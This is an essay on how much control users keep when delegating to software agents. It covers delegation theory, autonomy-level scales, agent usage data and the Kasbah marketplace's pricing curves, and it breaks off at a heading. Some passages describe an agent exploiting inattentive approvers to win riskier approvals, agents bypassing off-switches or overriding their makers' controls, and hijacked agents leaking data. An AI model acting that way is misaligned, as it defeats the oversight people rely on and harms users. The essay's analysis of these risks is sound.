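# Levels of autonomy in delegated software agents and the loss of user control over strategy

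## What a user hands over to a software agent

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions for a user without a command for each action. The user can be a person or an organisation (much of the literature says client, delegator or principal instead). Examples include programs that bid in auctions and newer ones that operate a web browser or write code from a plain-language request. In every case the user gives up some decisions before anyone knows exactly what situations the program will meet. Which decisions the user gives up depends on the instructions. A user can fix every step, set a few numbers, pick among ready-made plans, or name a goal and leave the rest to the program.

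When a person asks a software agent to sell a used camera on an online marketplace, the *task* consists of an action (selling the camera) and its intended result (the camera gone and the money in the person's account). A *parameter* is a value the user sets to limit or adjust the agent's behavior, such as a minimum price of $300 or a deadline of thirty days. The *strategy* is the rule or plan the agent uses to choose its actions as things happen. For example, it might start at $400 and lower the price by the same amount every day, or hold at $400 until the last two days and then drop to $300. The agent's *discretion* consists of the decisions about the task that the user leaves to it.

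Both strategies respect the same parameters, but they can produce very different results. Suppose the only serious buyer arrives on day ten and will pay $370. Under the steady decline, the price has fallen to about $367 by then, and the camera sells. Under the stubborn strategy, the price is still $400, so the buyer leaves, and the agent's price cuts at the end of the month attract no one. If the only buyer instead arrives on day twenty with $400 to spend, the stubborn strategy earns $67 more. A user who set the limits and the deadline has not chosen between these strategies, though it may well feel like having told the agent what to do.

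### What passes from user to agent

Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), write a task as τ = (α, g), where α is the action and g is the state of the world that should result. They write "A delegates τ to B" as Delegates(A B τ). Anyone who delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and anyone who delegates a result also delegates at least one action that produces it, though they may not know which. The seller who asks only for $300 by the end of the month has therefore also delegated some course of action without seeing it first.

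Delegation, as Falcone and Castelfranchi define it, does not require a request. Suppose a marketplace runs a program that shows new listings to people who recently searched for similar goods. A seller knows this and relies on it instead of advertising, but has no say in how the program picks its audience. They call this *weak delegation*, in which the user merely exploits what the agent would do anyway. Their conditions for it all concern the user's state of mind. The seller wants the result, believes the program can produce it and will do so in time, and prefers to get it that way. The seller therefore plans on the program doing the work and on not doing it personally. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat the beliefs and the preference as the user's trust in the agent, and the plan as the decision to rely on it.

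*Strict delegation* rests on an agreement in which the user asks, the agent accepts, and each knows that the other knows this. Formally, the agent must believe that it has the power to do the task, intend to do it, and be committed to the user. These conditions are hard to apply literally to much software, since a program that lowers a price by $3.33 a day has no real intentions. The theory does allow delegation to a non-cognitive agent, but only at the basic level, where the whole relation can exist in the user's head. A weaker version of strict delegation is still useful for describing software. The user makes a request, the program takes it as its task, and from then on the wording of the request affects what happens.

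### Closed and open delegation

Wording can be more or less complete. In *closed delegation* the user specifies the whole task and expects nothing from the agent except the execution of one or more elementary actions. In *open delegation* the user specifies the task incompletely, either by naming a complex or abstract action without its steps or by naming only a result, and the agent must find the means. Everything in between is possible as well. Here is the camera sale at three points along the way:

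- "List the camera on this site at $400 with these photos. Accept the first offer of $400 or more. Take the listing down after thirty days."
- "Ask $400 at first, don't go below $300, and sell it within thirty days."
- "Get me a good price for my camera."

The first instruction is about as closed as an instruction to sell something can be. The second is partly open because the user sets the bounds and the agent decides how to move the price within them, how to answer a low offer and whether to wait for a better one. Under the third, the agent also chooses the marketplace, the price range and the deadline, and it has to decide what a good price is. It might trade the camera in at a shop for credit, and the user never specified whether that counts as doing the task.

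Falcone and Castelfranchi separate openness in the plan from openness about whether and when to act. The instruction "If someone offers $350, accept" states its condition in full, while "If a decent offer comes in, accept" leaves the agent to decide what counts as decent and when an offer meets that standard. Falcone and Castelfranchi add in a footnote that even a fully stated condition leaves a little discretion, because the agent has to test whether the condition holds, and that test can be complicated. For example, if a buyer writes "$350 if you include the lens," the agent has to decide whether that is an offer of $350.

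Close to this is the delegation of *initiative*. An agent with initiative acts at a moment of its own choosing, in response to what it finds in the marketplace, without the user's command as the trigger. It may close the sale at three in the morning. The user may never learn why then. (Falcone and Castelfranchi also count unrequested help as initiative, and that produces surprises of a different sort.)

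These definitions distinguish what the user believes he or she is delegating from how the agent interprets the delegation, and the two can differ. A seller who writes "ask around $400" may think of the price as settled, while the agent treats "around" as room to go down to $360. The agent has not disobeyed the seller. It interpreted the instruction as open delegation, while the seller meant it as closed, and Falcone and Castelfranchi expect this kind of mismatch to cause conflict.

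### Why not specify everything?

Users sometimes leave instructions open out of laziness or for convenience, but Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that the more important cases are those where users can't do the job alone because they lack up-to-date local knowledge, expertise, speed of reaction or some physical skill. A seller writing instructions on Monday doesn't know which buyers will get in touch on Thursday, what they will offer, or that a shop across town is about to discount the same model. A fully specified plan would have to cover all of that beforehand. Adding more rules wouldn't solve this, because the missing information either doesn't exist yet when the user writes the instructions or will be visible only to the agent.

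They go further and claim that delegation to an autonomous agent is always partly open, because the agent has to monitor and adapt its actions as it goes. This seems right for anything that works in a changing environment, and the buyer with the lens is a small example. The openness is close to negligible for a script that renames files in a folder. Closed delegation is probably best treated as a limit that real cases approach.

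When a user openly delegates an action in the world, the user also delegates what Falcone and Castelfranchi call *meta-actions*: searching for a plan, applying it, and sometimes choosing between alternatives. The seller who names only the result therefore delegates the search for a strategy along with the sale, even without saying so.

If the user keeps part of the job, there may be no one who knows the whole plan. For example, the seller might agree to pack and post the camera while the agent negotiates. The agent promises a buyer delivery by Saturday, unaware that the seller is leaving on Friday for a week, and the seller doesn't know about the promise. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe such plans and count them as a strength because they see them as the source of flexibility in distributed work, but this is true only when the parts happen to fit.

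Their analysis sets aside the possibility that the agent has goals of its own, and this limit matters for the newer systems. They consider only departures from the user's wishes that come from an agent trying to help or from a user who asked for the wrong thing. Their theory, as stated, doesn't cover an agent that also serves the marketplace or whose training left it with other tendencies. The vocabulary still describes how much such an agent gets to decide, but it gives no reason to expect that the agent will use its discretion for the user.

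### The dispute over delegating at all

Falcone and Castelfranchi were writing at the end of a decade in which researchers argued over whether ordinary users should have agents at all. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory had the best-known of these debates at two conferences in early 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) sets out their positions.

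Shneiderman defended *direct manipulation*, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects. Each action is quick, incremental and reversible, and the screen responds within about a tenth of a second. He wanted users to understand what they see and be able to predict what the system will do, so that they take responsibility for the outcome. He used demonstrations to argue that people often don't need an agent. In one, a display of some 4,700 young offenders' cases showed odd lines that his team first took for a bug but that turned out to be drug arrests, all from one county on one day. He argued that it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate what a person sees at a glance.

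Maes thought this was no longer adequate. Twenty years earlier, a computer had held only what its user put there. By 1997 it was connected to a constantly changing network that nobody had organised, the typical user had no training, and the number of things to keep track of kept rising. People delegate when they have too much to handle. Her group's examples included Kasbah, a marketplace in which agents bought and sold second-hand goods for their users. A seller could tell an agent to ask $12 for a music CD, go no lower than $9, take up to two months, and hold the price until near the end. This is similar to the partly open camera sale, except that the last instruction also fixes some of the strategy.

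Maes's best argument compared agents to car mechanics. Even with a perfect interface for repairing her engine, she would still want a mechanic to do it. She conceded that this gives up some control over the details, but she didn't mind as long as the job was done more or less satisfactorily. This answers the claim that better interfaces remove the wish to delegate, but it is a weaker answer to Shneiderman's worry about responsibility. The argument also depends on the stakes, as Maes acknowledged. She worked on applications where mistakes do little harm because she believed it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing.

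By the end of their debate, Maes's and Shneiderman's positions had become similar. Maes called agents a complement to good interfaces and insisted that users must be able to understand them and never feel out of control. Shneiderman accepted adaptive machinery "below the table" as long as the part the user deals with stays predictable. Maes also pointed out that Shneiderman mostly studied professionals working with well-organised data, while she studied untrained people on the web, which explains much of their disagreement.

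If an agent is useful because it knows things the user doesn't, the user can't predict its every move, and demanding full predictability amounts to demanding closed delegation. The user can still predict the agent's behavior in broader terms. In Kasbah, for example, the seller doesn't know what the CD will fetch, or whether it will sell at all, but does know it won't sell for $8. Shneiderman passed on a related complaint from an AI researcher that users seeing an automated planning system for the first time tended to ask for a way to change certain parameters, which the designers hadn't put in the interface.

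Delegation also takes effort before it brings any benefit. *Delegating to Software Agents* (Milewski and Lewis, 1997) draws on research into how people delegate to other people, where this is a familiar problem. Someone has to explain the job and then check the work. That effort is worthwhile if the agent takes over a month of haggling for a $350 camera, but briefing an agent on a single email may take longer than writing it.

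### What people delegate now

For most of the years since, people argued about general-purpose agents with little evidence of what ordinary users would hand over. The use of agents built on language models is starting to provide that evidence. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied Comet, Perplexity's browser, which has a built-in assistant that can click, type and fill in forms on websites. The data run from July to October 2025. The researchers took a random sample of 100,000 people who used the agent, and used automated classifiers to sort every request in which it took control of the browser or acted in another application. Five of the six authors work at Perplexity.

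Productivity work (documents, accounts, email and the like) made up 36% of these requests, learning and research 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. The single most common task was help with course exercises, at about 9%. The more telling numbers lie inside the categories, where one can compare looking with committing:

| Area | Requests that include searching | Requests that include the committing step |
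|---|---|---|
| Flights and transport | 93% | 9.5% (book) |
| Lodging | 93% | 5.5% (book) |
| Restaurants | 74% | 25% (book) |
| Goods | 72% | under 5% (purchase) |

Users seem to keep the irreversible step for themselves in some tasks but not in others. People had the agent find a hotel but mostly did not have it book the room. Similarly, 33% of email requests involved writing or editing a message, while about 10% involved sending one. But 66% of job-hunting requests had the agent complete an application, which is also a consequential step. Users seem to be more careful with money than with their reputation, or else they find job applications so tedious that they stop caring.

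The data don't show which is true. Yang and colleagues warn that a user may break a job into pieces and give the agent only some of them, so a booking missing from the data may be one the user made by hand afterwards. They also excluded the rare requests that triggered more than one call to the browser or an application, which probably removed some of the longer jobs. The classifier's task labels matched those in a reference set of 1,000 requests 81% of the time, which is too inaccurate to measure small differences, but such errors could hardly turn 5.5% into 93%. The users were also early adopters. The taxonomy has no category for selling one's own goods, such as a camera.

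Shares by topic also don't show how *open* the requests were. In one sample request from the study, the user asks the agent to unsubscribe them from all promotional emails that arrive more than twice a month. By the standards of 1999 this is nearly closed, because the action is elementary and the user has stated the frequency as a number. The word "promotional" is still open, and the agent's reading of it determines whether the user keeps getting the local theatre's newsletter. The user may not get a chance to correct that reading. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Comet carries on by itself once started, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before sensitive operations.

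Users also misjudge the agents they delegate to, which gives them a poor basis for deciding which parts of a job to leave open. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) had 31 people try advertised uses of two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. Participants were generally impressed, but their ideas of what the agents could do were often wrong.

Requests have also grown larger. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski et al., 2026) compared sessions that began with nearly identical requests in two Perplexity products, its search tool and a newer agent called Computer. The search tool worked on its own for 33 seconds per session and the agent for 26 minutes. People using the agent also more often combined several interdependent subtasks in one request. With the search tool, they might have split the job up themselves and decided the order and purpose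 of the steps, but they left those decisions to the agent.

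## How levels of autonomy are measured

A *level of autonomy* is a step on a scale that ranks agents by how much they decide or do without the user. Researchers have proposed many such scales since the 1970s. Most run from one to five or one to ten, with a human in charge at the bottom and a machine in charge at the top. Despite this similarity, the scales aren't interchangeable, because they rank different things: who can veto an action, what role the user plays, how much of a program's course a model determines, or how much freedom an organisation permits.

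### Ten levels, and a revision

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed the best-known scale while studying how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. In the form that later authors usually reprint, it has these levels:

1. The computer gives no help, and the human makes every decision and takes every action.
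2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
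10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

Suppose a buyer offers $350 for the camera. At level 3 the agent shows the seller a few possible replies. At level 5 it drafts an acceptance and waits for the seller's approval. At level 6 it accepts in an hour unless the seller objects, so the camera can be sold while the seller is asleep. Between levels 7 and 9 the agent's freedom to act stays the same, and only its reporting to the seller changes.

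*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, criticizes the scale for describing who has authority over a decision but not what the decision is about. A program that acts without telling anyone is at level 10 whether it picks the font of the listing or empties the seller's bank account.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and rates how automated each one is, from low to high. An agent selling a camera might monitor comparable sales, estimate a fair price, leave the choice of price entirely to the seller, and then post the price the seller chose. Its ratings would be high, high, low and high. Averaging them would hide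 that the seller makes the decision, and that the seller makes it using information the agent selected.

Parasuraman and his coauthors meant this model to guide designers in deciding what to automate and how far. They were cautious because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Miller accepts that the model is an improvement but sees its four functions as coarse groups of many separate tasks. It is more useful to specify that the machine decides where to point the sensors and reports its choice to the operator than to call information gathering "highly automated".

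### The role left to the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They name each level after the role the user still plays.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Control left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and drives the work, calling on the agent for help | Full control of the workflow; the agent takes no action without the user's call or approval |
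| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan and the agent's output directly, and can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives feedback, preferences and direction | Can ask for changes, pause the agent and have it redo steps, but may be unable to take over |
| L4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, resolves blockers, signs off on consequential actions | Picks in advance which actions need approval, then approves or rejects them |
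| L5 | Observer | Reads activity logs | An emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues work through one request at all five levels, using the same model and tools each time. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At L2, the user rewrites the agent's plan and does the data analysis themselves. At L3, the user can't edit the plan but can object to it, for example by telling the agent to leave out the numbers until the user has seen its research questions. The agent then produces a new plan. At L4, the agent shows its plan for information only. It chooses the datasets itself, interrupts the user when a tool needs an access key, and asks them to approve or reject the report's format.

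The step from L3 to L4 matters most for a user who cares about strategy, because at L4 the user keeps a say over selected actions but the agent no longer invites comments on the plan that produces them.

The levels are also meant to be independent of how capable the agent is. A program that only does arithmetic but runs unsupervised all day would be more autonomous than a very capable agent that has to consult its user before every action. Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's Operator, one of the agents that Shome and colleagues gave to their participants, at L2. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so an L3 agent in a chain of agents may consult its user without any person hearing about it.

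### The program's course, and what an organisation permits

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Hugging Face, ranks agents by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's output, which has no effect on what happens next. At the second level, the model picks which of two paths the program takes. At the third, it picks which function to run and with what inputs. A *multi-step agent*, at the fourth, also decides whether to continue and what to do next, while people decide only which functions exist. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code, and the paper lists the system alone as being in control.

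An engineer could place many programs on this scale by reading their source code, without watching anyone use them. That is convenient, but Feng and colleagues object that it misses the interaction between user and agent, which is what they want to rank. The scale also uses "human" for both the programmer and the user. If a programmer at the marketplace fixed every step of the sale, Mitchell and colleagues count this as human control, even though the seller may have had no part in it.

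*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the car industry's self-driving scale to AI agents. Its levels run from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (usually the user) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight or control. At A.2 the principal must be ready to take over at any moment, at A.3 the system needs the principal's input only for critical decisions, and at A.4 it works alone in certain circumstances and under oversight in the rest.

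One framework rates agents on autonomy, generality, goal complexity and *efficacy*, which is the agent's power to affect its surroundings. Efficacy has its own grid, on which the score rises with the size of the effects the agent can cause and with how directly it touches the physical world. An agent that can only observe scores zero in any environment. The efficacy score separates a program that recommends trades from one that executes trades worth millions, though the two might rate the same on autonomy alone.

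Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a July 2026 proposal from ExxonMobil, use two scales where others use one. Their capability scale, C1 to C5, covers what an agent can do, from recognising patterns up to running an entire operation. Their scale of allowed autonomy, A1 to A5, covers what the organisation lets it do:

- At A1 a person calls the agent for one bounded task at a time.
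- At A2 the agent only advises.
- At A3 it acts under supervision, and its actions need approval, a way to reverse them or some other safeguard.
- At A4 people set the goal and the limits and don't approve individual actions.
- At A5 people set only policies.

(An A1 agent may execute a small task while an A2 agent may not execute anything, so the freedom to act doesn't rise at every step.)

An agent's permission level (A) cannot exceed its capability level (C). Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, even at A1, the organisation should redesign the application before deploying it. ExxonMobil runs one agent system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of C4 but has permission only for A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data downstream. Another system helps engineers who face about 20,000 field reports a year. The company rates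 it C3 but limits it to giving advice (A2), because no one can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well.

Zheng and colleagues criticise Feng's levels for lacking a procedure to assess capability and consequences. The criticism is fair, although Feng and colleagues had already separated capability from autonomy. The two papers differ more over who chooses the level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues address the developer, while Zheng and colleagues address the organisation that deploys the agent. A private individual who uses an agent to sell a camera is usually neither the developer nor the deploying organisation.

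### One agent on three scales

In a hypothetical case, a user types "Get me a good price for my camera" to a language-model agent. The agent writes and runs short programs to collect the prices of similar cameras, then works out a plan and displays it. It asks the user before it posts the listing, changes the price or accepts an offer.

| Scale | Position | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 5 of 10 | It proposes a sale and completes it only after approval |
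| Feng and colleagues | L4 of 5 | The user sees the plan but only signs off on consequential actions |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Top of 5 | It writes and executes new code |

The same agent correctly gets a different rating on each of three scales because they measure different things. It is in the middle of one because the user can veto every sale, near the top of another because the user has little to do with the planning, and at the top of the third because the user doesn't know what code it is running.

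A much simpler program could lower the price by $3.33 a day, sell to the first buyer who accepts, and then tell the seller. It would be at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, well above the language-model agent, and around L4 or L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale if the seller can do little except watch. But it would be at the bottom of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, below the language-model agent, because it contains no model.

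This matters because people attach warnings and rules to the labels. Zheng and colleagues treat an AI coding agent that commits its changes to a source-control repository as acting reversibly, which fits A3 on their scale. If the agent also runs the code it writes, it would count as fully autonomous under the table in Mitchell and colleagues. Their text defines full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints," and a coding agent confined to a test environment may not meet that definition. It is hard to tell whether the camera agent meets it, because the approvals constrain what it does on the marketplace but not its price-gathering programs.

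### Approving a step without choosing the plan

Several of these scales use approvals to measure how much control the user keeps, but approvals are a poor indicator of who chose the strategy.

Suppose the camera agent sends its user four requests over two weeks: list at $429, decline an offer of $365, take the listing down on Thursday, and relist on Saturday at $389. The user approves each one. The agent chose this sequence because its price data suggest that new listings get most of their attention in the first day, that weekend buyers pay more, and that a visible cut from a higher price attracts offers. The user knows none of this. They could have stopped any of the four actions, but they didn't choose the strategy and couldn't have come up with it. The agent is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale throughout, the same level as if the user had devised the plan and the agent had merely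 checked before each step.

The same ambiguity exists within Feng's levels if one looks only at the approvals, because L1 and L4 agents may both suggest an action and wait for the user to approve it, and the button on the screen can be identical. At L1 the user is carrying out their own plan and judges whether the suggestion fits, whereas at L4 the user judges one part of the agent's plan. Feng and colleagues rightly also classify agents by who plans, which places the two cases far apart.

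One could object that this asks too much of users. Pattie Maes's car owner approves a repair that only the mechanic could have worked out, and most people would consider that owner sufficiently in control. Similarly, a veto is useful even to someone who doesn't understand the agent's plan, since the camera can't be sold for $200 unless the user agrees to that price. This is a reason to value approval as protection against bad actions, but the user may still not have decided how to sell the camera. In open delegation, the agent searches for a plan, and adding approvals afterwards doesn't return that search to the user. Asking the user to approve the whole plan helps somewhat, if they see the alternatives the agent rejected and can tell why they were worse.

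Feng and colleagues list further weaknesses of the approver's role. Users may rubber-stamp requests, and an agent with its own aims could exploit their inattention to gradually get riskier actions approved. The agent also has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to ask about. If it doesn't see that taking the listing down will forfeit a fee, it won't ask the user first.

### Several dimensions or one number

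The disagreements above suggest that autonomy isn't a single quantity, as researchers on *adjustable autonomy* have long said. An agent has adjustable autonomy if its freedom can change while it works, for example when a user takes over one part of a job and later gives it back. *Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Bradshaw et al., 2004) distinguishes an agent's ability to look after itself from its freedom from outside control. An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other, so anyone who wants to raise its autonomy has to specify which kind they mean.

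Miller gives the objection its most usable form. He describes delegation as a position in a *delegation space* with three dimensions:

- **Abstraction** is how high-level the task is. "Get me to LAX on Monday" leaves more to an assistant than an order to book a nonstop flight on a particular website.
- **Aggregation** is how many resources the assistant controls. An assistant who can spend $5,000 of the company's credit has more autonomy than one who must ask about anything over $100.
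- **Authority** is how far the assistant can decide without coming back.

Miller describes authority with seven relationships instead of the ten levels. With *full* authority, the agent doesn't even have to report to the user. With *inform*, it must report, but the user can't intervene. With *override*, it proceeds unless the user steps in. With *approval*, it submits one or more plans and waits for the user to approve one. With *recommend*, it proposes a plan, and the user decides what to do and who will do it. With *monitor*, the user plans and the agent comments. *None* means no delegation has taken place.

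Authority over a task is separate from authority over resources, so describing one act of delegation takes four values: the task, the authority over the task, the resources, and the authority over the resources. Levels of authority can vary within a job. In Miller's example, a machine has to photograph a target using a drone. It might need approval for takeoff, have full authority over the route, and only recommend how to take the picture. It might be free to use its own company's drone but need permission to use the battalion's.

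In Miller's account, automation increases if any of the values increases, but this rule can't rank two agents when each is higher on a different value. For example, one agent might have the task of selling the camera but need approval for every step, while another only answers buyers' questions but has full authority to do so. The first has the more abstract task and the second has more authority, so neither is higher overall. Any scale that ranks one above the other depends on how authority is weighted against abstraction, and this weighting is usually unstated.

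*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that researchers and companies still had no standard definition of "agent." It treats autonomy as one of five dimensions of agency, along with interaction with the environment, learning, goal-directed behavior and coherence over time.

Most people who still want a single level have to make decisions about many agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who themselves use four dimensions, argue that without gradations of autonomy, regulators would apply one standard to very different systems, which would burden harmless agents or let dangerous ones through. Zheng and colleagues argue that review panels, which include lawyers and risk managers as well as engineers, will apply a framework inconsistently or ignore it if it is too complicated. That argument supports having few levels, but it doesn't show that the levels capture everything, and Zheng and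 colleagues themselves use two scales and a separate risk assessment.

Feng and colleagues propose a more formal use, the *autonomy certificate*, a digital document that sets the maximum level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A developer would submit the working agent to an outside body (a government agency, a nonprofit or a company), together with an "autonomy case" arguing that the agent stays at or below a given level, such as L3. The outside body would run private tests and issue the certificate if the agent's behavior matched the case. Other developers and agents could then read it. A new tool or environment would require a renewal.

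One proposed way to find an agent's level is an *assisted evaluation*. Testers choose a success threshold *T* and first have the agent try the tasks alone. If it reaches *T* on all of them, it is rated L5. Otherwise they repeat the test with an approver, then with a consultant, and so on until the agent succeeds. Reaching L1 takes five rounds, so testers may instead start at the level they think is most likely.

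This test doesn't quite fit the certificate, because the certificate concerns how much an agent involves its user, while the test finds the least help the agent needs to succeed. Developers might make a capable agent consult its user whenever one is available but carry on if nobody answers. Tested alone, the agent would succeed and be rated L5, even though it works like an L3 agent when a user is present. The rating therefore depends partly on capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep out of the measurement.

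Still, the reply to Miller seems right within limits. A single level is informative when the task, tools and environment are fixed before a level is assigned, as they are in both the certificates and ExxonMobil's reviews. It is much less informative for a general-purpose agent, which may sell a camera one day and reorganise a company's files the next. For such agents, a rule about a particular action may be more useful than a rule about a level. Miller's example is the standing military rule that a human must approve any release of weapons, however free the machine is in everything else.

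### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that no one should build agents at the top of their scale, because the more control people cede, the more ways the system can harm someone. Unlike a chatbot, an agent acts on its wrong answers, and its later steps build on the error. An attacker who hijacks an agent can make it leak confidential information, then use that information to attack the user's reputation or finances and find new victims. Misplaced trust makes these risks worse because people stop checking the agent's work. An agent free to write and execute any code could also override its makers' controls. Mitchell and colleagues argue that semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

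The paper acknowledges that some benefits also rise with autonomy; for instance, an agent that needs less guidance is more helpful. It supports its claim about risk by reviewing research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, then reasoning through values such as accuracy, consistency and safety one at a time. This makes the direction of the trend plausible, but without a count of harms at each level, it doesn't show how steep the trend is, or that the last step is so much worse than the one before that development should stop exactly there.

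Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they defend two exceptions. The first is when the material is so complex that a user's intervention would introduce errors the agent would have avoided alone. The second is when the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its mistakes can't reach the outside world. The second exception is stronger, because a user who can't understand the material also can't tell whether the agent has avoided the errors. Someone would first have to show the agent's advantage on cases where people can check the answer.

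The two papers also concern different agents. Feng's L5 agent still has an off-switch, while Mitchell and colleagues worry most about systems that could get around one. Someone could consistently accept some L5 agents and reject systems that could bypass their off-switch. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose A.5 means no oversight or control, consider that level undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are robustly aligned and significantly limited. An agent that sells cameras to strangers on a public marketplace would fail the containment condition.

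## Parameters, strategies and goals that a user can set

Levels of autonomy rank whole agents, but a user works with a simpler interface, such as a form for entering a few numbers, a short menu of strategies, or a text field for typing a goal.

One way to compare parameters, strategies and goals is to keep the user's setting the same and see what still changes. If two agents with the same instructions always do the same thing in the same market, the instructions determine what they do. In an experiment at Anthropic, however, two agents with the same instructions sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $38 and $65, so something other than the instructions determined much of the price.

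### Numbers on a form

Kasbah, the marketplace that Pattie Maes's group built at the MIT Media Laboratory, let users set numbers and choose from a menu. Chavez and Maes described the first version in *Kasbah* (1996). After describing the item for sale, the seller filled in six parameters: the date to sell by, the desired price, the lowest acceptable price, how the price should fall between the two, whether the agent needed approval before closing a deal, and whether it should send an email when it reached an agreement. Buyers filled in a mirror image of this form, with a highest acceptable price instead of a lowest. Users could later change their prices and dates, and look up which agents theirs had talked to and what offers it had received.

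Chavez and Maes compared this to asking a personal assistant to sell something for the best possible price and trusting the assistant to work out how. But the agents had little to work out. An agent started at the desired price and lowered it on a fixed schedule, reaching the lowest acceptable price at the deadline, so the seller could have calculated the asking price at any point in the sale. The agent contacted every interested buyer once before contacting any of them again, giving priority to buyers it had never contacted and then to those whose last offers were highest.

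The prices and the date are only limits, so they don't guarantee a sale. If a seller enters $100 as both the desired and the lowest price, the agent never lowers its asking price. Chavez and Maes expected sellers who wouldn't accept less to fill in the form this way.

### Three price curves

The menu governed what happened between the limits. Chavez (1997), in *Kasbah*, his MIT thesis, gives this formula for a selling agent's asking price:

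P(t) = D − (t/T)^N × (D − L)

D is the desired price, L is the lowest acceptable price, t is the time since the user created the agent, and T is the total time the agent has. N is 1 for the linear curve, 2 for the quadratic and 3 for the cubic. Until the deadline, t/T is less than 1, so raising it to a higher power makes it smaller and keeps the price up for longer. Buying agents use the same formula with a plus sign, so their offers rise from the desired price to the highest acceptable one. *Kasbah@MIT* (Smith, 1998), a thesis on the version that Maes's group later opened to the whole university, uses the same three exponents.

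Suppose a seller wants $100 and will accept $50. Halfway to the deadline, the linear agent has given up half of the $50 difference and asks $75. The quadratic agent has given up a quarter and asks $87.50. The cubic agent has given up an eighth and asks $93.75. The designers named these strategies after temperaments:

| Time elapsed | Linear ("anxious") | Quadratic ("cool-headed") | Cubic ("greedy" or "frugal") |
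|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $87.50 | $96.88 | $99.22 |
| 50% | $75.00 | $87.50 | $93.75 |
| 75% | $62.50 | $71.88 | $78.91 |
| 100% | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |

If buyers are patient, the choice of curve matters less than it appears from the table. Suppose the only buyer offers $80 and waits. The linear agent's price falls to $80 after 40% of the time, the quadratic agent's after 63% and the cubic agent's after 74%, and all three sell for $80. The curve affects the sale price if buyers leave or raise their offers.

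Chavez and Maes give an example with rising offers, in which an agent sells the ace of spades. Its asking price falls from 100 to 50 in a straight line over 3 minutes and 46 seconds. The keener of two buying agents raises its offer from 70 to 110 in a straight line over 4 minutes and 46 seconds. By the formula, the two prices meet after about 83 seconds, at about 82. If the seller had chosen the cubic curve, with all else equal, they would have met after about 136 seconds, at about 89. The seller would have gained 7 by waiting another 53 seconds, at the risk that someone else would offer a spade in the meantime.

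Users who choose from a menu also can't select a strategy that its designers left out. For example, a Kasbah user selling a camera can't hold the price at $400 until the last two days of the month and then drop it to $300. The closest option is the cubic curve, which lowers the price to about $319 by day 28.

### What the form left out

The user's choice of numbers and curve didn't fully determine the sale price. Suppose the camera's seller chooses the linear curve, so the agent is asking about $333 on day twenty, when a new buyer's agent arrives that is willing to pay $400. In the version Chavez describes, the agent that makes contact asks for the other agent's current price and, if that price is better than its own, offers to deal at it. So the camera sells for $400 if the seller's agent makes contact first and for $333 if the buyer's agent does. The marketplace program gave the agents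 their turns in random order, so chance determined which side gained the $67 difference.

The form had no box for this, so neither user could change it. The programmers changed it in the 1996 version, so that an agent making contact offered its own current price, which reversed the advantage. People in the first user test also noticed that their agents sometimes took an acceptable offer when a better one was available. Chavez attributed this to an oversight in his code, which was part of every user's strategy until he fixed it in later versions.

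Kasbah's agents also treated the prices that other agents stated as true. If a seller's agent stated a price of $60 but refused every offer of $60, a Kasbah buying agent would keep offering $60 to no effect. This did no harm while Chavez's group wrote all the agents, but he expected that outsiders' agents might one day bargain so much better that they would completely exploit his. Smith thought that sellers were fairly safe from buyers who simply wait for the price to fall, because a buyer doesn't know the seller's deadline, lowest price or curve. But an agent that its user can predict is also easier for opponents to predict. People in the first user test knew that all the agents followed fixed schedules, and they took this into account when they set their own prices.

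### Why the designers kept the agents simple

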